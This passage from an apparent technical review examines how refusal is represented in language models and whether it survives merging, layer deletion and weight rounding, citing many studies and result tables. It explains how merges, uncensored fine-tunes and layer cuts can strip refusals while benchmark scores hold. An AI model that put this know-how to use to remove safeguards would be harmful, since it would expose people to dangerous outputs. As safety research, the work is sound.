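The six-out-of-six result is thin evidence that refusal is more concentrated at this depth. On SGXSTest, five of the Qwen pair's seven blocks tied at 3 refusals and all eight of the Llama pair's blocks scored 0, so the tie-break decided both searches. In each of the other four searches, the winning block led by one refusal. The 100-prompt test put layers 8 to 11 first again, but their lead over layers 20 to 23 was 13 refusals to 11, well within chance. The half of the Qwen model without layers 8 to 11 restored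 at least as many refusals on every test as the half with them. There may still be some extra concentration at this depth, since the same block kept tying or narrowly leading.

Within that block, layer 8 seemed to contribute most to refusal in the Qwen pair. Copying it alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks, compared with 7, 3 and 10 for the whole block. Copying layers 8 and 9 together restored only 2, 3 and 2.

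On a larger scale too, adding another aligned block lowered the number of refusals at some point in five of the six searches. The Qwen pair reached 24 refusals on TwinPrompt with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. The Llama pair reached 8 on SGXSTest with six blocks and fell to 4 with seven. Refusals on the 100-prompt test peaked at 64 and ended at 61.

Some of these drops are probably noise, because the models sampled their replies with some randomness. Zong and colleagues also tested the transplants for over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts, adding the blocks in the three orders that their searches had produced. The order makes no difference once all seven blocks are in place, so the Qwen pair's three final tests were of the same model, yet they counted 3, 3 and 6 over-refusals out of 30. The search method also makes a drop at the end more likely, because each earlier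 step uses the highest of several noisy scores, while the last step has only one block left to test.

The Llama pair gives better evidence that blocks depend on each other. Its eight blocks restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. The last block added, layers 20 to 23, raised the count from 12 to 21, the largest jump in the sequence, although the search had not selected it in any of the seven earlier steps. Refusal in that model seems to need many parts working together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is stored in one small, self-contained part.

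In the Qwen pair, over-refusal transferred along with refusal. The full MLP transplant refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the attention transplant refused 2. In the Llama pair, the full MLP transplant refused no harmless prompts from TwinPrompt, but only five were available.

The study covers two model pairs of similar size and uses only prompts on which the two models in a pair already disagreed. It also shows only what is enough to bring refusal into a model. It did not test whether deleting layers 8 to 11 from an aligned model would stop the refusals.

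### Several directions and shifting circuits

The single refusal direction has not held up as the whole story. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions with the same effect, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of them. A cone here is every vector of the form

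λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Every model they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, though the effect of the weakest directions in a cone faded as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the team erased one, the other often weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. The team therefore set a stricter test of independence, in which erasing one direction must leave the other's share of the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, though each was weaker than the original refusal direction. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than erasing the original.

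This is largely compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough to switch refusal off and on, because a model could have several such directions. One weakness of the cones is that Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all towards the same example replies, which they produced using the original direction.

Different kinds of refusal also look different inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests that the different kinds share a core mechanism with some variations. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhao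 and colleagues that recognising harm and refusing have separate directions. A model can still recognise a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. An edit to the weights could presumably have the same effect.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five Llama and Qwen models, they computed the alignment task vector, which is the weight change from the base model to its aligned version, and picked out the directions in which that change was largest. Further training on harmful data and on mathematics disturbed these directions equally, whereas harmful data should have disturbed them more if they were specific to safety. The team then kept only the part of each weight change from this further training that lay along these directions, and compared it with an equally large part along random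 ones. The part along the alignment directions preserved more of the mathematical skill, but also more of the harmfulness.

They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harm by filtering these directions out of the weight change. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. When they compared the main directions of each weight change, mathematics training and harmful training matched most closely, more closely than harmful training and alignment did. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

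A refusal direction could still exist despite these results, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared large groups of directions, and two groups can overlap heavily while still differing along one direction out of thousands. But the results make it doubtful that a task vector contains a removable refusal part and a separate remainder. This is a problem for merging, because a mathematics task vector and a refusal task vector are likely to change the model along the same sensitive directions.

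The small sets of critical weights are also unstable. Li and colleagues ran four published methods for finding "safety regions", including those Wei and colleagues used, on ten different sets of harmful prompts. If a model has one true safety region, a method should find the same weights whichever prompts it uses. They measured overlap as the number of weights found every time divided by the number found at least once. For the two scoring methods from Wei and colleagues, overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 when they excluded the weights that ordinary tasks also need, the step that had produced the 3% figure.

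Li and colleagues take this as a failure to find a stable region. But the measure is strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten results, and ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially no overlap. A core of weights recurs across the results, while the weights around it vary. For the scoring methods, they vary with the topic, so prompts about similar harms gave more similar regions. An edit might therefore weaken refusals about drugs more than refusals about cybercrime, and a test with few topics could miss the difference.

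*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) searched three pretrained models, before safety training, for a circuit, meaning a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by itself. Without safety training, the models already refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests. In each model, the team found a circuit of less than 1% of the parameters that refused 100% of harmful requests when the other MLP neurons were switched off. A circuit that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%, so the removal test is more convincing. With the circuit switched off, Llama-3-8B complied with 91% of harmful requests, up from 48%, and switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

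Repeated searches from scratch on the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26. Two random picks of that size would overlap by about 0.004, so the circuits share much more than chance would produce, but most of each one is replaceable. The circuits also changed during safety training. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, even though each search started from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which should make neighbours look alike.

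Their training experiments suggest that the location of refusal is partly accidental. They applied safety training to only the circuit or, for comparison, to only an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Llama-3-8B complied with about 50% of harmful requests before this training, about 5% after training in the circuit, and about 20% after training in the random weights. Training in the circuit worked better, but training can put a fair amount of refusal almost anywhere. Refusal may therefore sit in different weights in two models that have the same architecture but different safety training.

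### What each view predicts

None of these experiments averaged two whole models or repeated a layer, so what they imply for such edits is a prediction.

| If refusal is mainly … | Averaging with a model that lacks it | Deleting layers | Repeating layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few weights that other abilities don't need | can vanish while benchmark scores hold | matters only if the layers contain those weights | matters only if the layers contain those weights |
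| one direction that many layers write to | weakens with the chat model's share | weakens a little with each layer | strengthens, with more over-refusal |
| concentrated around layers 8–11 | depends on the shares used in those layers | worst when the cut includes them | strongest effect when they run twice |
| several directions or interchangeable circuits | fades gradually, some topics first | survives small cuts | changes little |
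| entangled with general ability | lasts about as long as the chat model's other skills | falls along with benchmark scores | falls along with benchmark scores |

More than one row can be true at once. Many layers could write to a few related directions, with the middle layers contributing somewhat more than their share, and this would fit most of the evidence. If so, small edits that preserve a model's general ability should usually preserve most of its refusals too. Edits aimed at the shared directions would be the exception, because they can act on every layer's contribution at once.

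The effect of averaging is the hardest to predict. A merge that keeps half of the refusal training might produce half of the usual push along the refusal direction, but a model either refuses a request or doesn't. If the full push is far more than a request needs to trigger a refusal, half will be enough. If it is only just enough, refusals could disappear quite suddenly as the share of refusal training falls, probably starting with borderline requests. Merging two parents that both refuse is safer when they descend from the same chat model, because their refusal weights are nearly identical and averaging barely changes them. If the parents learned to refuse separately, they may rely on different circuits, and the merge would keep each at half strength. That is a concern because, in the Llama transplants, single blocks did almost nothing alone but restored many refusals together.

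On the direction view, repeating layers should make a model refuse too much if the second pass adds the same update as the first. It may not, because the second pass receives input that the first has already changed. Zong and colleagues found that extra aligned weights sometimes lowered refusal, so it is uncertain whether repeating layers would raise or lower it.

Depth pruning should distinguish between these views most clearly. Layers 8 to 11 lie about a third of the way through these models, outside the first and last few layers, which Sun and colleagues found tolerate change least. If refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, someone could delete them, see only a modest fall in benchmark scores, and publish a model that has lost far more of its refusals than of its other abilities. Refusals and benchmark scores should fall together if refusal is entangled with general ability.

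## Does refusal survive when models are averaged together?

Most refusal behavior usually survives averaging if at least one parent refuses firmly and the person merging hasn't tuned the merge for something else. But some merges, including at least one that thousands of people downloaded, answer harmful requests more often than any of their parents.

### One unsafe parent

Hammoud and colleagues first raised this question in 2024 by studying a common kind of merge. It combines a chat model that refuses harmful requests with a specialist that knows more about some field but refuses less, with the aim of getting the strengths of both in a single model. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the chat models. The specialists were OpenBioLLM-8B for biology and medicine, MAmmoTH2-7B for science and engineering (STEM), and WizardMath-7B for mathematics.

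They gave each model the 1,733 unsafe prompts in the BeaverTails-30K test set, and LLaMA-Guard 2 classified every reply as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of safe replies. They treat this as a refusal rate, though it would also count harmless replies that dodge the question.

They merged with TIES, DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES) and SLERP, and chose the settings in three ways. The grid search tried every combination from a short list (nine for TIES, ten for SLERP) and kept the one with the best domain accuracy. The skill search used the evolutionary method described earlier, scoring merges on example questions and answers from the specialist's field. The third search added examples of refusals to those questions and answers. They also tried LM-Cocktail, a weighted average that gives more weight to the models that best predict the example answers.

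| | Llama-3 + OpenBioLLM: safe replies (%) | Biology accuracy (%) | Mistral + MAmmoTH2: safe replies (%) | STEM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| Specialist alone | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| TIES, grid search | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 53.3 |
| SLERP, grid search | 82.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 53.7 |
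| TIES, skill search | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| DARE-TIES, skill search | 80.1 | 73.8 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| SLERP, skill search | 86.0 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| LM-Cocktail, skill only | 92.6 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| TIES, skill and safety | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| DARE-TIES, skill and safety | 96.1 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 54.0 |
| SLERP, skill and safety | 90.7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 54.0 |
| LM-Cocktail, skill and safety | 94.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 53.2 |

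A merged model can be safer or less safe than the average of its parents. With grid search, the Llama merges gave 82.3% to 89.3% safe replies, well above the midpoint between their parents (73.1%). The Mistral merges fell a little below their parents' midpoint (78.2%).

Llama-3 alone gave unsafe replies to 2.1% of the prompts, while the Llama merges did so for between 10.7% and 17.7%, five to eight times as many. But the merges beat both parents at biology, so someone who checked only that benchmark would have called them a success.

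The model mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which had over 3,000 downloads by June 2024, combines seven parents with DARE. It gave 53.0% safe replies, lower than any of its parents. The parents ranged from 61.8% to 93.0%, with an average of 77.5%, and three of them scored above 91%.

### Why choosing for skill can lower safety

Compared with grid search, the skill search lowered safety in five of the six two-model comparisons. The drop was largest when Hammoud and colleagues merged three models: Mistral (91.6% safe replies), WizardMath (80.0%) and MAmmoTH2 (65.0%). Grid search gave 76.5% with TIES and 72.8% with DARE-TIES. The skill search gave 49.1% with TIES and 48.3% with DARE-TIES, about 16 and 17 points below the least safe parent.

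Part of the reason is that the search did not measure refusal. It kept the coefficients that best reproduced the example answers, and none of the example questions was meant to be harmful, so a merge that had lost its refusals could score as well as one that had kept them. The specialists, which refused less, had also generated the example answers, so the more a merge resembled them, the better it scored.

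That explains why a merge might become as unsafe as its worst parent, but not why it would become worse. One possibility is that the specialists took refusal training away twice over. As explained earlier, adding a specialist that descends from the raw model can remove some of the chat model's refusal training r. Adding two gives

θ_raw + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)r + λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the specialists' own training. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.7, r has a coefficient of −0.4, so the merge doesn't just lose the refusal training but moves in the opposite direction. This is a guess about these particular merges, and it ignores the trimming in TIES. With two parents it would take a coefficient above 1, yet two of the Mistral and MAmmoTH2 merges also fell 3 to 4 points below MAmmoTH2.

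The skill search was also rather bad at finding skilled merges. Its three-model TIES merge scored 56.2% on ARC, a test of school science, against 59.2% for grid search, which also selected for skill. When the researchers replaced the specialist's made-up biology questions with real ones from the benchmarks' validation sets, safe replies from the TIES merge of Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM rose from 79.8% to 89.7% without any safety examples, about the same as with grid search. Selecting for skill can therefore reduce safety, but the size of the loss depends a lot on the examples used. Trying a few settings and keeping the one with the best benchmark score is closer to the grid search, so the 49% result probably overstates the loss of safety from doing that.

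### Adding refusals to the search

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat refusal as one more skill. An uncensored model wrote harmful questions on 14 topics, and every parent answered them. LLaMA-Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and the researchers kept one per question at random, discarding questions that no parent refused. The search then minimised

L_safety + αL_skill

where each L is the merge's error in reproducing one set of answers, and α was 0.3.

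Safety rose for every method and every set of parent models. The Llama merge reached 96.1% with DARE-TIES, within two points of Llama-3, and the three-model merges recovered to 76.6% and 81.1%. Two-model merges lost at most half a point of domain accuracy compared with grid search, and the Mistral ones gained slightly. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. That is a small job for a laboratory, but many hobbyists don't have the hardware.

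The method can't create refusals that no parent has, and the merged model may be much less safe than its safest parent. The merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 gave only 78% safe replies, though setting MAmmoTH2's coefficient to zero would have kept Mistral's 91.5%. The search therefore gave up roughly 13 points of safety to gain MAmmoTH2's specialist skill. Raising α to 1 in the Llama merge cut safe replies to 88.9% and didn't improve accuracy.

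Small differences between these scores don't mean much, because searches with 200, 500 and 1,000 examples of each kind gave 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0%, with no consistent trend. LLaMA-Guard 2 both chose the refusals to imitate and graded the results, which may have inflated the scores somewhat. The scores also don't rule out over-refusal, which multiple-choice biology tests probably wouldn't reveal.

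### When the other parent is harmless

OpenBioLLM gave unsafe replies to half the prompts, so it isn't surprising that merging it into a chat model made that model less safe. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a new skill from the effect of an unsafe parent. They merged each of three chat models with either a mathematics fine-tune or an uncensored fine-tune, using four methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, for 120 merges in total. They tested each merge on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed.

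Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 17%. Merging in the mathematics model never raised those rates, and at some coefficients they fell to 9% and 7%. This apparent improvement mostly reflects the judges' errors on requests for copyrighted text, so the sensible conclusion is only that the merge did no harm. Merging in the uncensored fine-tune raised the rates to as much as 61% and 54%.

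Mistral-7B, by contrast, already answered 48% of the requests before merging. Merging raised this to between 51% and 65%, with little difference between the mathematics and uncensored fine-tunes. In the 2024 study, the pair that fell below its midpoint also used an earlier version of Mistral as its chat model. Two teams using different tests therefore found that Mistral's refusals were easy to lose, which fits the idea that merging first destroys refusals that were only just strong enough.

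Harmful answers became gradually more common as the uncensored parent's share of the merge increased. In Qwen, they rose from 20% to 26% at a coefficient of 0.2, 46% at 0.6 and about 61% at 1, where the plain merge is the uncensored model. The model may still switch suddenly from refusing a particular request to answering it, but this doesn't happen at the same coefficient for every request.

The four methods' results were within 3.5 points of each other, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the task vector matters rather than the algorithm. But each of these merges added a single task vector to a chat model, so there were no conflicts between vectors for TIES to resolve. The result therefore provides little evidence about merges with several specialists.

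Harmless training data doesn't guarantee a safe merge either. When the team merged Qwen with a model fine-tuned on general instructions, harmful answers rose from 20% to 28%. A merge that refuses plain requests may also still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. On a sample of 50 requests, an automated attack succeeded on 28% to 38% with Qwen's mathematics merges, compared with 6% to 12% with Llama's. But the attack succeeded on 48% with unmerged Qwen, so the merges inherited this weakness from the chat model.

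In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) merged ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 2's chat models. The merged models gave no harmful answers when the harmful requests had no attack added.

Which model the specialists were fine-tuned from probably explains much of this. If a specialist is trained from the chat model, its task vector contains only the changes from that training, so the merge keeps all of r whatever coefficient the specialist gets. Model cards that name a base model often show whether a specialist was trained this way.

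### When refusal crowds out something else

Refusal can also be the behaviour that survives best. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. One learned to classify medical prompts by harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, using almost 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The team merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. They later retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, to match the classifier, and repeated the merges.

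| | Harm levels correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Matched data: harm levels correct (%) | Matched data: jailbreaks refused (%) | Matched data: harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
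| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

In the original merges, refusal of jailbreaks fell only from 88% to between 81% and 85%. Classification fell from 77% to at most 12.9%.

The linear merge helps answer the earlier question of whether half of the refusal training produces half of the refusals. It kept the refuser's task vector at half strength and still refused 92% as many jailbreaks as the refuser did. Gemma refused 28.7% before this training, so the merge kept 88% of the gain. With the weaker refuser, it kept only 62% of the gain. Heavier training seems to have pushed refusal well past what most prompts needed, so that half of the task vector was still enough to refuse them.

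Over-refusal also survived. The merges refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the refuser and 7% for the original Gemma.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the difference in size between the two task vectors. In every layer, the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's. TIES favours larger entries when it chooses between conflicting signs, and it chose the refuser's sign in 73.5% of conflicts. The vectors weren't simply cancelling each other, since they pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. SLERP gave nearly the same results as linear averaging because the models were so similar that mergekit fell back on the linear method.

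Matching the data was meant to test this explanation. The smaller training set cut the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. If the size of the weight changes decides what survives, classification should have recovered. With DARE-TIES it recovered slightly, to 20%, while refusal fell to 29.2%, about where Gemma started. With the other three methods, classification stayed at or below 10.5%, slightly worse than before.

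The researchers interpret the rerun as evidence that the task vector's size was the immediate cause, with the caveat that the new refuser was also weaker, refusing 77% of jailbreaks instead of 88%. Because both the vector's size and the refusal rate fell, the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers suggest rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging, which would separate them.

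The evidence that task vector size explains the results is decent for DARE-TIES but weak for linear averaging, which halves every entry rather than selecting the large ones. Classification may have failed under linear averaging only because half of the classifier's small task vector wasn't enough, regardless of the other model in the merge. Merging the classifier with untouched Gemma would test this.

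It is also doubtful that the merges lost the ability to recognise harm, although the paper's subtitle, "When Refusal Overwrites Recognition", suggests they did. Guessing among four equally common labels would score about 25%, so scores below 1% most likely mean that the model refused or chatted instead of giving a label. The merges may still have represented degrees of harm internally and only stopped reporting them.

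The attention heads that a merge relies on are evidently a poor guide to whether an old behaviour still works. The team searched for the smallest set of heads that each model needed for its task, though each set was one of several possible solutions. Every merge still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the classifier had needed, but none could classify. The DARE-TIES merge relied on just 5 of the 17 heads that only the refuser had needed, but it refused the most jailbreaks of any merge.

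### Sharing the merge among five specialists

Refusal survives merging less well when it comes from one small fine-tune among several. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained five specialists from Qwen 3.5 at each of three sizes, one each for safety, mathematics, code, instruction-following and languages other than English. They merged all five and measured refusal on HarmBench. The figures below are for specialists trained until their error on held-out examples was lowest.

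| Merging method | 0.8B: requests refused (%) | 2B: requests refused (%) | 4B: requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

A simple average gives the safety specialist a one-fifth share, and little refusal survived. TIES leaves zeros out of its averages, so a weight that mattered only to the safety specialist keeps more of its change. That probably explains why TIES did two to three times as well here.

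Greedy soup adds a specialist only if doing so improves the merged model's benchmark score. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it may therefore leave out the safety specialist, which would be another case of selecting for skill at the expense of refusal. But the simple average, which always includes that specialist, scored almost the same. Either greedy soup seldom left it out, or its one-fifth share of the simple average had very little effect.

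They also trained the specialists for up to five times as long. With longer training, the simple average's refusal rate at 4B fell from 25.5% to 6.0%, while the TIES merge reached 68.5% at three times the usual length. They recommend training specialists longer when merging with TIES or similar methods, for safety as well as accuracy. But at 2B, the TIES merge's refusal rate fell from 36.0% to 16.5% at three times the usual length, so the advice isn't reliable for improving refusal.

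### Mixing a chat model with its own base

Some people merge a chat model back towards its base model, which can reduce the overconfidence caused by post-training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports the gap between how confident Gemma-3-12B was and how often it was right on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The gap was about 2 points in the base model and 53 in the chat model. An equal merge of the two had a gap of 27 points and got 44.1% of the questions right, more than the base model (42.4%) or the chat model (39.8%).

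Because such a merge dilutes the refusal training, its safety was tested at nine mixing ratios with two tests, though neither measures refusal. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge, and lower scores are safer.

| Chat model's share | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
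|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the chat model with the base model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by 25. The same Gemma mix scored 76.2% on a standard instruction-following test, almost as high as the chat model's 77.1%. If refusal behaved like the ToxiGen score, it would be gone long before anybody noticed a change in general usefulness. It may not, because ToxiGen seems to be a coarse measure. Gemma's base model and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, which is odd for four different models.

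Hu and colleagues argue that none of this creates new danger, because anyone can already download the base model, and merging it with its chat version gives a model at least as safe as the base alone. They call the base model a "Safety Floor".

Their own figures don't quite support that. All nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen, by 1 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored above both parents on hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.6 points over the base. These gaps are small, and some may be noise, but they are all in the less safe direction, which counts against a safety floor.

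Hammoud and colleagues found that a merge can be less safe than every one of its parents. Their three-model merges fell 16 points below the least safe parent, and the public seven-model merge fell 9 points below its own. These results don't refute the floor for the case Hu and colleagues had in mind, because Hammoud and colleagues merged separately trained specialists, not a chat model with its own base, and measured replies to harmful requests. But they do show that the floor can't be assumed without evidence from refusal tests.

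A base model is also an odd standard for safety because it has little training in following instructions and may respond to a harmful request by rambling or adding more questions. The equal Gemma merge followed 47.5% of instructions in the test above, compared with 19.4% for the base model. A merge like that could be more useful than the base model to someone with bad intentions, even if both contain the same knowledge and refuse equally often.

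The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a model without refusals can make this merge themselves, so publishing one adds little. But the argument doesn't cover people who download the merge for its better calibration and assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have become popular choices for merging. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged safety-tuned chat models with reasoning models from DeepSeek and measured how often the merged models gave harmful answers on HarmBench.

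| Model family | Safety-tuned parent (%) | Reasoning parent (%) | Linear (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | TIES (%) | DARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 46 | 31 | 40 | 2 (broken) | 0 (broken) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | 26 | 6 | 11 | 46 | 6 |

The two best scores in the 7B row don't show that refusal survived, because those merges produced gibberish, which the HarmBench judge didn't count as harmful. They solved fewer than 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and their perplexity was about 2,400 for TIES and 506,000 for DARE, compared with 9 and 31 for the parents. The DARE merge of Llama also solved under 1% of the GSM8K problems, so its 4% score may also be unreliable.

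The trouble at 7B may have arisen because the parent models were less closely related than those at 14B and 32B, and averaging works badly on distantly related models. DeepSeek built its 7B reasoning model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, while it built the 14B and 32B ones from the general version.

At 14B and 32B, linear merges stayed close to the safety-tuned parent in both safety and ability. Their answers were harmful 10% and 6% of the time, respectively. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 14B linear merge solved 13% of the problems, compared with 20% for the safety-tuned parent and 63% for the reasoning parent, so it gained none of the reasoning ability the merge was meant to add. Task arithmetic did better on both measures at 14B, solving 37% of the problems with 9% harmful answers.

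The TIES results are the most worrying in the study. The 14B merge gave harmful answers to 56% of requests and the 32B merge to 46%, about 2.7 and 1.8 times the rate of the worse parent. Both merges could still reason, solving 80% and 92% of the GSM8K problems, and nobody had searched for coefficients at the expense of safety. TIES would have favoured the reasoning vector if it was larger than the safety vector, but that would only explain why the merges became as unsafe as the reasoning model. Why they became less safe than that model is an open question.

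Yang and colleagues designed a method to avoid the trade-off. It computes gradients once on sample data, without training. It keeps the safety-tuned model's changes to the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, and the reasoning model's changes to the 5% with the smallest. It then drops changes to any weight that appears in both sets and adds the rest at full strength. The merged 14B model gave harmful answers to 3% of requests and solved 47% of the AIME problems. This suggests that reasoning and refusal aren't inherently in conflict, although the team tuned and tested the method themselves.

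Merging seems to become more stable as models get larger. *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111B-parameter model, found that linear merges lost only 1.8% of the specialists' performance on average, and that very few candidate merges failed badly at any capability. But an average over many skills is weak evidence about refusal, and the 32B TIES merge shows that a model can be large, capable and much less safe than its parents.

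### What predicts whether refusal survives

The parents' own safety is the best guide to a merged model's safety, but it works better for plain averages than for other methods. The studies by Hammoud and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues include seven pairs of parents merged by linear averaging or SLERP without a skill search. All seven merged models were between their parents in safety, and all but the Mistral and 7B Qwen merges were closer to the safer parent.

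TIES and DARE are less predictable than plain averaging. The merges measured furthest below their least safe parent, by 16 to 35 points, all used one or both methods. Yet TIES also preserved refusal best when Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists. A plain average always lies between its parents' weights, but TIES and DARE drop some weight changes and enlarge or favour others, so the result can fall outside that range, for better or worse.

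Refusal is more likely to survive a merge when its task vector is the largest, for two reasons. Heavily trained refusal can still work after averaging weakens it, and TIES favours larger changes when vectors conflict. A chat model's original post-training may well produce a large task vector, but a small safety fine-tune merged with four others is less likely to survive. The evidence on size comes mainly from one pair of 1B models, so it is less reliable than the evidence on parents.

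The third condition is the objective used to choose the coefficients, which can matter more than having a safe parent. Mistral gave 91.6% safe replies, but merging it with two specialist models, using coefficients from a search that ignored refusal, produced a model that gave 49%. This condition is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can test the parents, or subtract the base model's weights from theirs to measure the task vectors. A published recipe lists the final coefficients, but not how many other merges the maker tried or which scores they used to choose among them.

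## Does refusal survive when layers are removed or weights are cut and rounded?

In the most detailed study so far, deleting layers weakened refusal in all four models, though it damaged mathematical ability far more. Rounding weights to 8 bits makes little difference to refusal, while the effect of rounding to 4 bits ranges from negligible to severe. Zeroing carefully chosen weights can make a model refuse more often.

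### How depth pruning chooses layers

Most depth-pruning methods delete the layers that change the residual stream least. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measure this with a score they call Block Influence:

BI = 1 − mean of (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖)

Here x_in is a token's vector as it enters the layer, and x_out is its vector as it leaves. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so a layer that leaves the vector's direction unchanged scores 0. Men and colleagues average each layer's score over the tokens of a sample text from PG19, a collection of books, and delete the layers with the lowest scores. They cut 10 of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B, and its MMLU score fell only from 55.0 to 52.2.

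Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a block of consecutive layers instead. They compare the vector that enters the block with the one that leaves it, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

at the last token of each sample text. They calculate d for every possible starting layer and delete the block with the smallest value. For a single layer, the two scores depend on the same cosine: a similarity of 0.95 gives a Block Influence of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10. The methods differ when several layers go, because Block Influence can pick layers from different parts of the model.

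After removing layers, Gromov and colleagues usually fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. MMLU scores held steady up to a threshold and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half its layers before this drop, while the Qwen models they tested could lose only about a fifth.

These results depend heavily on the test used. Scores on school mathematics and commonsense reasoning fell with any amount of pruning. When Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to give one letter per question rather than the long run of sensible text that a summary needs. A refusal is also generated text, so MMLU may miss damage to it.

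### Why a layer that looks redundant may matter for refusal

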